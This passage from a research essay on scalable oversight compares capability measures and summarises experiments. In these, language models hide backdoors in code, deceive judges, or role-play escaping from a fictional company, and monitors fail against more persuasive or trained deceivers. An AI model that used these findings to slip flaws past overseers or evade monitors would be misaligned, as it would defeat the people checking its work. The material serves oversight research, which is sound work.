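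GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. That is more than the 10 points between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which do differ in loss. OpenAI had trained o1 with RL to reason at length before answering, and loss does not measure the benefit. The same effect is smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

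Which scale to use depends on what the experimenter will ask the models to do. Someone who wants a model to review code today should probably trust the index, because the review will draw on everything the model learned, including in RL. Weak-to-strong experiments differ because they start from pretrained models. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives a model knowledge, and later training lets the model use it. On that view, loss indicates how much there is to elicit, while the index indicates how much developers have elicited so far. This roughly matches the distinction between actual and potential ability in Cotra's exchange with Demski. The match is inexact because a model may learn new skills in RL as well as get better at using those it already had.

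Relying on loss leads to odder conclusions when the models were released further apart. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Judged by loss alone, an experiment in which GPT-4 oversaw GPT-5.2 would have hardly any capability gap.

### The case for using one number

Supporters of loss as a measure don't deny that RL matters, and Pachocki says that step-by-step reasoning raises ability without lowering perplexity. Their best argument is that loss gives early warning. Developers can fit a curve to the losses of small training runs and predict the loss of a large one before they pay for it. Kaplan agrees that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Benchmark scores and time horizons, by contrast, require an existing model that works well enough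 to test. If the aim is to stop before an ability appears, a measure that researchers can forecast is valuable even if it misses part of what the finished model can do.

Loss can also keep measuring progress after models max out a benchmark. OpenAI was able to use the same kind of measurement from GPT-3.5 to its latest models, while MMLU and GPQA both stopped being useful during that period. Large falls in loss have so far come with large gains in ability. Anthropic's unreleased model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher index score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

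The lack of comparability between companies may matter less under Pachocki's proposal, because each company could apply a limit to its own models by comparing new ones only with its own older ones. Cotra welcomed OpenAI's publication of its figures and called perplexity "a natural metric to track". An employee of METR, writing in a personal capacity, considered perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute, because much of recent progress has come from greater efficiency.

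A capability index has supporters for similar reasons. It takes little work because it combines existing results, and it covers all the effects of training on a model. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, it reliably revealed a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. The index and the time horizon also show similar trends in recent years. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration in both and attributes it to reasoning models. It dates the change to April 2024 for Epoch AI's index and October 2024 for the time horizon.

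That agreement is some evidence that the two measures capture the same thing, though both rely on tasks with checkable answers and could share a bias. It also casts some doubt on loss as a measure, because loss fell slowly throughout 2024 and 2025 and did not start falling faster until early 2026. Someone tracking only loss would have missed most of the effect of reasoning models.

Kaplan would rather track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research than rely on a single scale. This is the better choice for deciding whether to release or keep training a model, because a company that games one measure may still be caught by another. But it gives no simple answer to how large a gap is.

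### Where would a human overseer sit?

All these scales were made to compare AI systems with each other. Oversight researchers also need to place a person on them, and it isn't obvious where a person would fall on any of them.

Loss is the least helpful scale for measuring the gap. People are worse at predicting the next word of a text than even small, old language models, so loss would rank them below GPT-2, a 2019 model whose mistakes any attentive reader could spot. If the overseer's position on a scale is supposed to show when supervision becomes difficult, loss would have put that point years too early.

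A capability index could include people if they sat the same tests. For example, researchers could use the score of the PhDs who took GPQA Diamond to estimate how capable a model with the same score would be. But the estimate would apply to a group of specialists, each answering questions in their own field. A chemist from that group might be near the bottom of the scale on a programming test, and would score differently with more time or a search engine. People would therefore occupy a wide band instead of one point, and a model could be above that band on some benchmarks and below it on others.

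METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, but it doesn't give people a score of their own. Someone with the right skills and enough time might finish a week-long task nearly every time and a month-long one less often, but nobody has established the task length at which such a person would succeed half the time. Most of the tasks are ones that people have done or could do. A horizon of a week doesn't mean that a model is superhuman at anything, because it could succeed on half of the tasks that take an expert a week and still be worse than that expert at every one of them.

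The horizon gives an idea of how much work it would take to check a model by redoing its task. At a horizon of 12 hours, a full check takes a skilled person a day and a half of work, and at 40 hours it takes a working week. The horizon is the same whether an overseer can check faster, for example by running tests, or can't check at all.

A more direct approach is to have people and models do the overseer's job and compare them. METR's November update came close to this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. People still seem to be better at this kind of work, which depends on judgement, even though the same generation of models can complete software tasks that take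 a week. Pachocki made a related point in September in *An Alien Mind* (2026), writing that the intelligence of these systems "is not directly comparable to human intelligence", and that it is becoming harder to tell how capable they are as they overtake people in more respects.

A company could know that its next model will have a loss of 0.70 and still not know what kind of monitoring the model will require, because no point on the scale marks where a given method of supervision stops working. Commenting on OpenAI's graph, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Until someone can predict this, companies will have to choose the proposed limit and the milestone by judgement, then test the oversight method on the model itself.

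## Is being better at the task the same as being better at defeating oversight?

Loss, capability indexes and time horizons measure how well a model predicts text, passes tests or finishes work, but not how well it can get bad work past the person or system that checks it. A company could therefore measure a capability gap correctly and still misjudge how hard the model will be to supervise.

An agent can be good at its assigned work without having much strategic ability, which is skill at anticipating and influencing the overseer, and vice versa. AlphaGo played Go better than any of its operators but had no model of them, so it could not have set out to mislead them. A mediocre bookkeeper who has worked with the same auditor for ten years may know exactly which entries the auditor will question.

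Most oversight experiments vary skill at the task and assume that the model cooperates. Neither Bowman and colleagues' chatbot nor Burns and colleagues' student models had aims that conflicted with their overseers'. Debate is only a partial exception, because the debater defending the wrong answer faces an equally able opponent. Wen and colleagues present evidence that a model's skill at defeating oversight can change separately from its skill at the task, but that evidence is disputed.

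If skill at a task and skill at defeating oversight always rose together, researchers could measure one to gauge the other. They can test whether the two rise together by having models compete as overseers and as adversaries.

### Two extra ratings for each model

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and an adversary, called Houdini. They had each of about 15 language models play both roles against the others in four games.

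Each model has a *general Elo*, a proxy for its overall ability. This rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses. Each model also has two *domain Elos* for every game, one for its results as overseer and one for its results as adversary. A model can therefore have a high rating for catching deception even if its rating for deceiving is low.

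Elo ratings come from chess. The difference between two ratings gives each side's chance of winning:

**overseer's chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((adversary's domain Elo − overseer's domain Elo) ÷ 400))**

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every rating in a game would change nothing, and a rating of 1,200 in one game can't be compared with 1,200 in another.

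Suppose an adversary's general Elo is 400 points higher than the overseer's. The overseer's chance of winning depends on how much general ability helps in that particular game. The *slope* measures this as the number of points of domain Elo that a model gains for each point of general Elo. If both roles lie on a single line with a slope of 1, the domain gap is also 400 points, and the overseer wins 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 9.1%, of the games. With a slope of 0.5, the domain gap is 200 points and the overseer wins 24.0%. With a slope of 2, the domain gap is 800 points and the overseer wins 1.0%.

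### A curve with two plateaus

A straight line can't be right at every level of ability. Engels and colleagues expect domain Elo to follow a line with a flat stretch at each end:

- Below some level of general Elo, a model is too weak to play, and small improvements make no difference. Their example is a toddler who can't make legal chess moves.
- Above that level, domain Elo rises with general Elo at a constant slope.
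- Beyond a second level, the model already plays as well as the game allows. Two superintelligent players would always draw at noughts and crosses.

For example, if domain Elo rises from 800 to 1,100 while general Elo rises from 1,100 to 1,300, the slope of the middle part is 300 ÷ 200, or 1.5.

To test whether real models follow this shape, the researchers had them write programs that competed in a simple counting game. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by opening with "1" and then ending successive turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. The ratings showed all three stages. Weak models often broke the rules, stronger ones improved steadily, and the strongest played perfectly, so further ability brought no gain.

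If the overseer and the adversary have both reached the upper plateau, where each does its job as well as anyone could, a more intelligent adversary is no more dangerous. Anyone can work out where that limit is in the counting game, but nobody knows where it is for a job like reviewing a million lines of code, or whether people are close to it.

### Which role gains more from ability?

The four games were meant to resemble real oversight problems. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, a judge chooses between two answers after three rounds of argument. As in the earlier debate experiments with hidden text, the judge can't consult the source article. In Backdoor Code, the adversary tries to hide a flaw in a working program, and the overseer inspects the result. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape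 from a fictional company, and another plays the system monitoring it. A third model narrates events and decides who has won.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general Elo rises | Adversary's rating as general Elo rises | Who gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises more slowly | Overseer |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Almost flat | Rises steeply | Adversary |
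| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | Overseer |

General ability helped the overseer more in three of the four games. This result is encouraging, but less so given the details of each game.

In Debate, more capable models may be better at misleading a judge even though the adversary's line is flat. Each match pairs one judge model with one debating model that argues both sides, so when the debating model improves, the case for the right answer improves along with the case for the wrong one. The flat line may therefore reflect a strength of the format rather than a limit on what a capable deceiver could do alone. It also depends partly on the questions. The result in the table comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Two other question sets gave similar results, although one was noisy. On a fourth, BoolQ, ability made little difference to either role.

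In Wargames, the adversary had to produce a plan that would convince the narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers had another model sort the adversaries' strategies into categories, and most adversaries used about the same mixture. They suggest this is why more capable adversaries didn't win more often. Their paper describes the adversary's rating as mostly constant, while their post about it, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes it as rising more slowly and less regularly than the overseer's.

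Backdoor Code gives the clearest evidence on whether skill at the task and strategic ability are the same. More capable models won more often as adversaries, but their advantage came from programming skill rather than skill at deception. The paper measured separately whether the model produced a flawed program that worked as intended and whether the overseer then missed the flaw. More capable models produced such programs more often, but once they had one, they were no more likely than weaker models to get it past a given overseer.

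A domain rating for "defeating oversight" can therefore largely reflect ordinary skill at the task. The more capable models in this game had not become more cunning, but their competence alone let them make more attempts that could succeed.

### When the adversary does gain

*FormalJudge* (2026), a study of ways to monitor AI agents, used four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, as both judges and agents, giving 16 pairings. For each size of agent, the judges assessed 200 records of deceptive behaviour and 200 of non-deceptive behaviour. Every method that relied on a language model's judgement became less accurate as the agents grew larger, and small judges did worse than large ones. The study attributes the decline to larger agents producing more convincing false evidence and more coherent false reasoning.

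The contrast with Debate may arise because the judges in *FormalJudge* read a record produced by a single agent. There was no opponent to point out what was wrong, so an increase in the agent's ability helped only the agent.

The study's own method relies on formal verification instead of a judge's overall impression. Its lead over the best of the other methods widened as the agents grew. An overseer can apparently avoid some of the contest by checking something that doesn't depend on how persuasive the agent is. This is easiest for tasks where someone can state exactly what counts as success.

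### Supervising a strong model in several steps

Engels and colleagues also ask whether a weak overseer could oversee a much stronger model through a series of intermediate models. In *nested scalable oversight*, a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. This resembles the bootstrapping that Burns and colleagues tried on chess puzzles, but here every step has to succeed, because a model that evaded oversight would then supervise the next one.

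The researchers divide the general gap into *n* equal steps. For each step, they read the two players' domain ratings off the fitted lines and use the Elo formula to find the overseer's chance of winning. They multiply these chances together, then repeat the calculation with different values of *n* and keep the highest product.

When both lines have a slope of 1, this reduces to a single formula. Let *G* be the general gap between the first overseer and the final adversary, and *D* the gap between their domain ratings:

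**chance that every step succeeds = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n) ÷ 400))^n**

The table shows this for two imaginary games. In both, the final adversary's domain rating is 400 points above the first overseer's, so direct supervision succeeds 9.1% of the time. In the first game, neither role has an advantage when two equally capable models play. In the second, the gap in general capability is twice as wide, but an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable adversary.

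| Number of steps | No advantage (*G* = 400, *D* = 400) | Overseer has advantage (*G* = 800, *D* = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 32.6% |

In the first game, splitting the gap into steps lowers the overseer's chance of winning. With two steps, it has a 24.0% chance of winning each and a 5.8% chance of winning both. In the second game, with four steps, the overseer has a 76.0% chance of winning each and a 33.3% chance of winning all four. A fifth step would make each contest slightly easier, but not enough to offset having to win one more.

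Engels and colleagues conclude that, counterintuitively, a wider general gap can make oversight easier if the domain gap stays the same, and the second game also shows why. With a wider general gap, the adversary needs more general ability to reach the same level at the game, so the models in between are weaker opponents. When the overseer's advantage is overwhelming, the best number of steps is roughly the general gap divided by 174, or about nine steps for a gap of 1,500.

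### The success rates at a gap of 400

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* then applies the calculation to the lines fitted to its four games. With the best number of steps and a general gap of 400 points, the success rates are 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Another version of the paper instead gives 51.4% for Debate and 9.8% for Wargames.

Wargames comes last even though its slopes favour the overseer. A slope describes only how quickly a role improves, and the adversaries in Wargames started strong, escaping often at all levels of ability. In Backdoor Code, the overseer started ahead, and even the strongest adversaries did not clearly win more than half their games against the weakest overseers, but adversaries gained faster as models improved. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend looking for forms of oversight that give the overseer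 both a head start and the steeper slope.

Even the result for Debate falls far short of safety standards in other fields of engineering. The paper cites American requirements of fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for civilian aircraft and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. By the Elo formula, an overseer would need a domain rating about 1,600 points above the adversary's to lose only one contest in 10,000. If one failure were enough to lose control permanently, oversight that worked 99% of the time would have less than a 50% chance of keeping control through 69 independent uses.

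These rates are also extrapolations. The listed models have Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no overseer in the experiments faced an adversary 400 points stronger. The researchers ran only single contests, not chains of steps, and calculated these rates by assuming that the fitted lines continue without reaching a plateau and that the steps are independent. They acknowledge that errors in a real chain might build up or cancel out. They also considered only equal steps, and a different spacing might do better.

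The calculation also assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer wins. In the games, the overseer wins by identifying a player, choosing the right answer, spotting a flaw or preventing a simulated escape. Losing in any of these ways doesn't make the model safer, so in practice someone would still have to use each win to produce a model fit to supervise the next.

### Role-play and Arena votes

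Engels and colleagues told the adversary models to deceive instead of training them to, because many of the models were proprietary and only the companies that owned them could retrain them. They concede that this may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. They are most cautious about Wargames, since describing an escape to a narrator is very different from carrying one out. They left out Claude 3.5 Haiku because it refused to play so often.

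There is some evidence that it matters whether a model is prompted or trained to deceive. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested lie detectors on models trained to deceive and on the same models when merely told to. In general, the detectors worked better on more capable models, which fits the hopeful results from Mafia and Debate. But every detector that didn't rely on a judge model did much worse on the trained deceivers. One of these detectors still reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 when models were told to behave like one group of the trained models. That suggests the detector failed because of the training rather than the kind of lie.

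Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect measure of general ability, because its ratings depend on which responses people prefer. The researchers attribute some models' failure to fit the curve in the counting game to this, and suspect that those models were better at pleasing voters than at reasoning. This is a particular problem for this study because strategic ability is close to the ability to win a person's approval, so a scale meant to represent general ability may already include some of the strategic ability that the researchers wanted to compare with it.

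### "Top human level" as a threshold

Companies already use judgements about strategic ability to argue that their models are safe. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that a misaligned model would need stealth at "top human level" to cause severe harm, since ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human employees. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues object that "top human level" has no precise definition and may be too high a threshold. A model could be superhuman at one skill such as programming, act faster than the people reviewing its work, or have more opportunities to do harm than any employee. DeepMind had listed all three possibilities itself. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues advise it to lower the threshold or make a stronger case that its oversight of AI agents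 would work.

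## Who is the weaker party when abilities are uneven?

A model that programs better than any of a company's employees but plans worse than most of them is neither above nor below "top human level". Anyone who wants to call one party the weaker overseer first has to decide how to compare parties that are better at different things.

### Comparing two lists of scores

Suppose an overseer and a model take the same three tests:

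| | Understanding the client | Writing code | Finding bugs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | 90 | 60 | 50 | 200 |
| Model | 60 | 80 | 70 | 210 |

One party is clearly weaker if it scores no better than the other on any test and worse on at least one. Mathematicians call this kind of comparison a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked, such as two parties that each outscore the other on at least one test.

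Adding up the scores always gives an answer, but the answer depends on how the tests are weighted. With equal weights, the model leads by 210 to 200. If the test of understanding the client counts double, the overseer leads by 290 to 270. The overseer takes the lead once that test counts more than one and a third times as much as each of the others.

The weighted total also depends on how each test is marked. Suppose a harder version of the first test gives the overseer 60 and the model 40. The overseer still understands the client better, but doubling the weight of that test now produces a tie at 230. Plain weakness doesn't have this problem because it depends only on who is ahead on each test, not on the size of the lead.

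Adding up scores also assumes that strength on one test makes up for weakness on another. If a job needs all three skills, the lowest score may matter most, and the model leads 60 to 50 when we compare lowest scores.

The more tests an experiment uses, the less likely it is that one party will be weaker on all of them. If a model had a 90% chance of beating the overseer on each test, and the tests were independent, it would win all of them 73% of the time with three tests, 35% with ten and 0.5% with fifty. With a single test, one party will nearly always score lower, which is one reason "weaker" seems simpler in experiments than it is.

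One way to choose the weights is to ask the people who do the work. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) had 410 employees in six occupational fields rate how much each of 18 basic capabilities matters for their tasks, then matched the ratings to the profiles of six AI systems. They acknowledge that such a match doesn't show whether a system is good enough. In their analogy, an athlete who can jump two metres will fail at three metres, however important jumping is to the event.

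In an oversight experiment, the weights should reflect what the overseer has to do. Someone who reviews code has to understand the client and find bugs, but may need to write almost no code. Without the middle test, the overseer in the example leads by 140 to 130, so the overseer is better at the part of the task that oversight requires, even though the model is better at the task as a whole.

### How uneven are AI systems?

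A system has a jagged profile when it is far above a comparison group on some tasks and below it on others. The term comes from the "jagged technological frontier" that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described in 2023 after a field experiment with management consultants. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) summarises the experiment as showing that AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that appeared similar. On a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with access to the model were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those without.

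The consultants overseeing GPT-4's work could not tell from how a task looked that the model would be bad at it. This difficulty is still relevant, although GPT-4's particular weaknesses are now in the past.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored two models on ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a highly proficient, well-educated adult would score the full 100.

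| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 is plainly weaker than GPT-5 on this list, scoring lower on seven abilities and the same on three. GPT-5 also ranks as plainly weaker than the well-educated adult, but only because the scores stop at ten. Hendrycks and colleagues describe current systems as "far smarter on some specific tasks" than educated people, which a capped scale can't show. Without the cap, probably neither GPT-5 nor the adult would be plainly weaker than the other.

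The totals give each ability the same weight, which Hendrycks and colleagues call one of many possible choices. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system scoring 90% on speed would earn nine points even if it could not retain anything between sessions. If storing new memories counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 32%. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

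In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a scale that extends further. They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then report what percentage of those people each system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties. So far they have drawn such profiles only for hypothetical systems.

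Even a perfect profile showing that a system beat the median person on each of the ten faculties would not show that it beat half the population on all ten, because the people below the median may differ from one faculty to the next. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be below the median on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be larger, but many potential overseers would still be better than the system at something.

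Recent results on professional work vary widely. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported a study in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

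*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) had already reported up to 85% accuracy on the journal's cases. The 21 physicians in that comparison correctly diagnosed 19.9% of the cases, but The Stack noted in *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* that they could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Access to reference materials may partly explain why the physicians did better in 2026, but the system still had a very large lead.

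Coding results look less impressive. FrontierCode, a test from the company Cognition, measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's changes to it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* explains that a solution scores zero if it fails any requirement a maintainer would insist on. On version 2.0, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison Anthropic published with the model in November 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists the older version separately, so scores on that version are not a baseline for this one.

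Scores are lower still for tax work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, models investigate a client's records, look for issues the client may have missed and prepare the work. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which has the highest listed score on GPQA Diamond, passes 4.8%. Meanwhile, other AI systems are proving theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

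These figures come from different systems, and percentages on different tests can't be compared directly. Physicians and MAI-DxO worked on the same cases, which supports the claim that the system is better than generalists at this kind of diagnosis. The FrontierCode, tax and GDP.pdf scores show that models often miss a professional standard, but they don't show whether professionals would do better.

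### The evidence for one general ability

Despite these contrasts, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

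Researchers also use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation among models, then the combination that accounts for most of what remains, and so on. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), the first three components account for about 97% of the variation. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

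Estimates of how much variance in scores the first component explains vary. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts it at about half. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks and cites an earlier analysis of 591 models that found 66%. The equivalent figure for people taking intelligence tests is usually 40% to 60%. Studies also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three in language models with another that found one, and attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests.

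The strength of the general factor also depends on which models are sampled. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. Similarly, early language models were bad at nearly everything and recent ones are good at most things, so a sample that covers several years will show a strong general factor even if the abilities have little to do with each other.

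Krakauer therefore also looked at shorter periods, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. This may mean models are becoming more specialised, but the 64% figure comes from only four models.

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, improving one underlying ability makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities rise together only because developers pay to improve them all. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its analysis, which combines strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models scored highest on this component, and Anthropic had concentrated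 on agentic coding.

An overseer has reason to care which explanation is right. If the deep explanation is right, a model's weak spots should shrink as the model improves in general. If the contingent explanation is right, a weak spot could last for years if no customer wants it fixed, then disappear within one release once a customer does.

A general factor among models does not, however, rule out a jagged profile relative to people. Here are three invented models and a person:

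| | Mathematics | Reading | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Middle model | 70 | 80 | 20 |
| Newest model | 90 | 100 | 30 |
| Person | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The models' scores on the three tests are perfectly correlated, so a single component would explain all the differences between them. Each model is plainly weaker than the next newer one. The oldest is plainly weaker than the person, but the other two can't be ranked against the person, even though the newest leads by 30 points in mathematics and 40 in reading.

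Real systems seem to resemble this example to some extent. Prunty and colleagues profiled six systems and found that performance varied more across capabilities than across model families, so the systems had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses.

"Weak" and "strong" are therefore fairly safe labels for a small and a large model from the same series, like those Burns and colleagues used, although Goel and colleagues found small supervisors with knowledge their students lacked. The labels are much less safe when the overseer is a person, and correlations among benchmarks don't change that.

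### Is the jaggedness real?

Genewein and colleagues leave open whether jaggedness is a fundamental property of AI or an artefact of comparing AI with people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives a reason to suspect an artefact, beyond the difficulty of choosing particular people, tasks and conditions. People fail at things that are trivial for machines, such as large-scale arithmetic, so "human-level" is a comparison with a set of abilities that is itself rather uneven.

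If researchers used an AI model as the baseline instead, its own profile would be flat by definition. Human abilities would look uneven, with people much worse than the model at long multiplication but much better at remembering last week's meeting.

In theory, the Legg-Hutter score is a measure that favours neither side. It averages a system's performance over all computable tasks, giving more weight to simpler ones. Genewein and colleagues note that this score would rise smoothly if an ideal algorithm received more computing power, although any actual system's abilities could still be uneven compared with people's. They also point out that two systems with similar scores may be good at very different tasks. The score hides these differences because it combines results from many tasks into one number, as the totals of 210 and 200 do.

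When people oversee a model, the question of which party is weaker matters less than it first appears, because the relevant comparison is between the model and its overseer. If the overseer is better on one item and the model on another, that remains true whichever of them is the standard.

Some unevenness would also remain under a different measure of ability. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes models that answer a prompt correctly but give a confident wrong answer when a small change is made to its phrasing, length or formatting. A system that correctly answers only one of two prompts with the same meaning is inconsistent by any standard.

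This local unevenness is probably harder to supervise than a broad weakness. Prunty and colleagues argue that a less capable system whose failures follow a pattern is easier to deploy than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. If a model is bad at reading charts, an overseer can check every chart, but if it misreads one chart in fifty for no visible reason, the overseer still has to check them all and will usually find nothing wrong.

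### Better on average, worse against one opponent

Most of these scores are averages over a set of tasks. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues studied how badly a superhuman system can do in the worst case. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained a program solely to defeat a fixed version of the Go program KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

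The second program was not good at Go, and human amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by leading it into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer's help to beat superhuman programs.

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so no single rating scale can represent all three results. By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, but its losses to amateurs would put it below players whom KataGo defeats.

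If each opponent counts as one item on a list, KataGo's ordinary win rate is a weighted total of its results against the opponents it usually meets, and by that measure it is far better than people. Once the adversary is added to the list, neither KataGo nor the amateurs can be ranked above the other, because the amateurs do better on that item. KataGo is therefore superhuman on average but not in the worst case, and more wins against professionals would strengthen only the first claim.

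Defending the programs has proved difficult. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They trained programs on hand-made examples of the problem, trained them repeatedly against new adversaries, and tried a different network design. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended program.

This is somewhat encouraging for overseers, because someone who would lose to a system in normal play may still discover where it fails. But the overseer can also have a hidden weakness. An AI monitor might catch more sabotage than any person on ordinary test cases and still miss nearly all of it from a model that had learned what the monitor overlooks.

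The adversary could practise against a version of KataGo that never changed, an advantage that a supervised model might lack. Developers could make such practice harder by updating a monitor often and hiding its verdicts from the models it watches. The Go results don't show how much this would help, and the adversaries that beat the defended programs could also practise against them.

### Can people and models catch each other's mistakes?

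Uneven abilities are useful for oversight if the two parties make different mistakes. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) considers combining AI models with different strengths to even out their weaknesses. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) studies combinations of people and models.

Between them, 416 people judged 3,957 questions on topics such as deception by AI models, unsafe plans by AI agents and factual accuracy. The human answer to each question was the most common answer among three people. The table compares these answers with those of a Sonnet model from Anthropic, and each figure is a share of all the questions.

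| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5% of the questions and the model on 65.3%, so the people were slightly weaker overall. But they were right on more than a third of the questions the model got wrong, which is 12.7% of all the questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%.

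That figure is a generous upper limit because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no question, a coin flip would also "correct" half of the model's errors. Shi and colleagues also chose datasets on which their screening models scored below 70%, because there is little to gain when one side is nearly always right.

A second AI model would have been less useful than the people. Sonnet's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with those of Google's Gemini, while the correlation between people's errors and models' errors was 0.41. On questions set aside for testing, choosing the correct answer whenever either a person or a model had given it would have produced 78.1% to 79.1% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when choosing between the two models. This fits the finding by Goel and colleagues that capable models tend to make similar mistakes.

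The researchers then tried two ways of helping people judge. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and answered those it was confident about.

| Human accuracy | No help | Three possible answers | Smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions the helping model got wrong | 36.7% (Sonnet), 36.2% (Gemini) | 20.6% | 21.8% |
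| Detailed plans that were unsafe | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed because people corrected far fewer of the model's errors but agreed with it more often when it was right. That agreement adds nothing if the model's answer is already available. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't prove the help caused the change, but the result resembles that of *Confirmation bias*, where people's own research made them more confident in a model's wrong answers.

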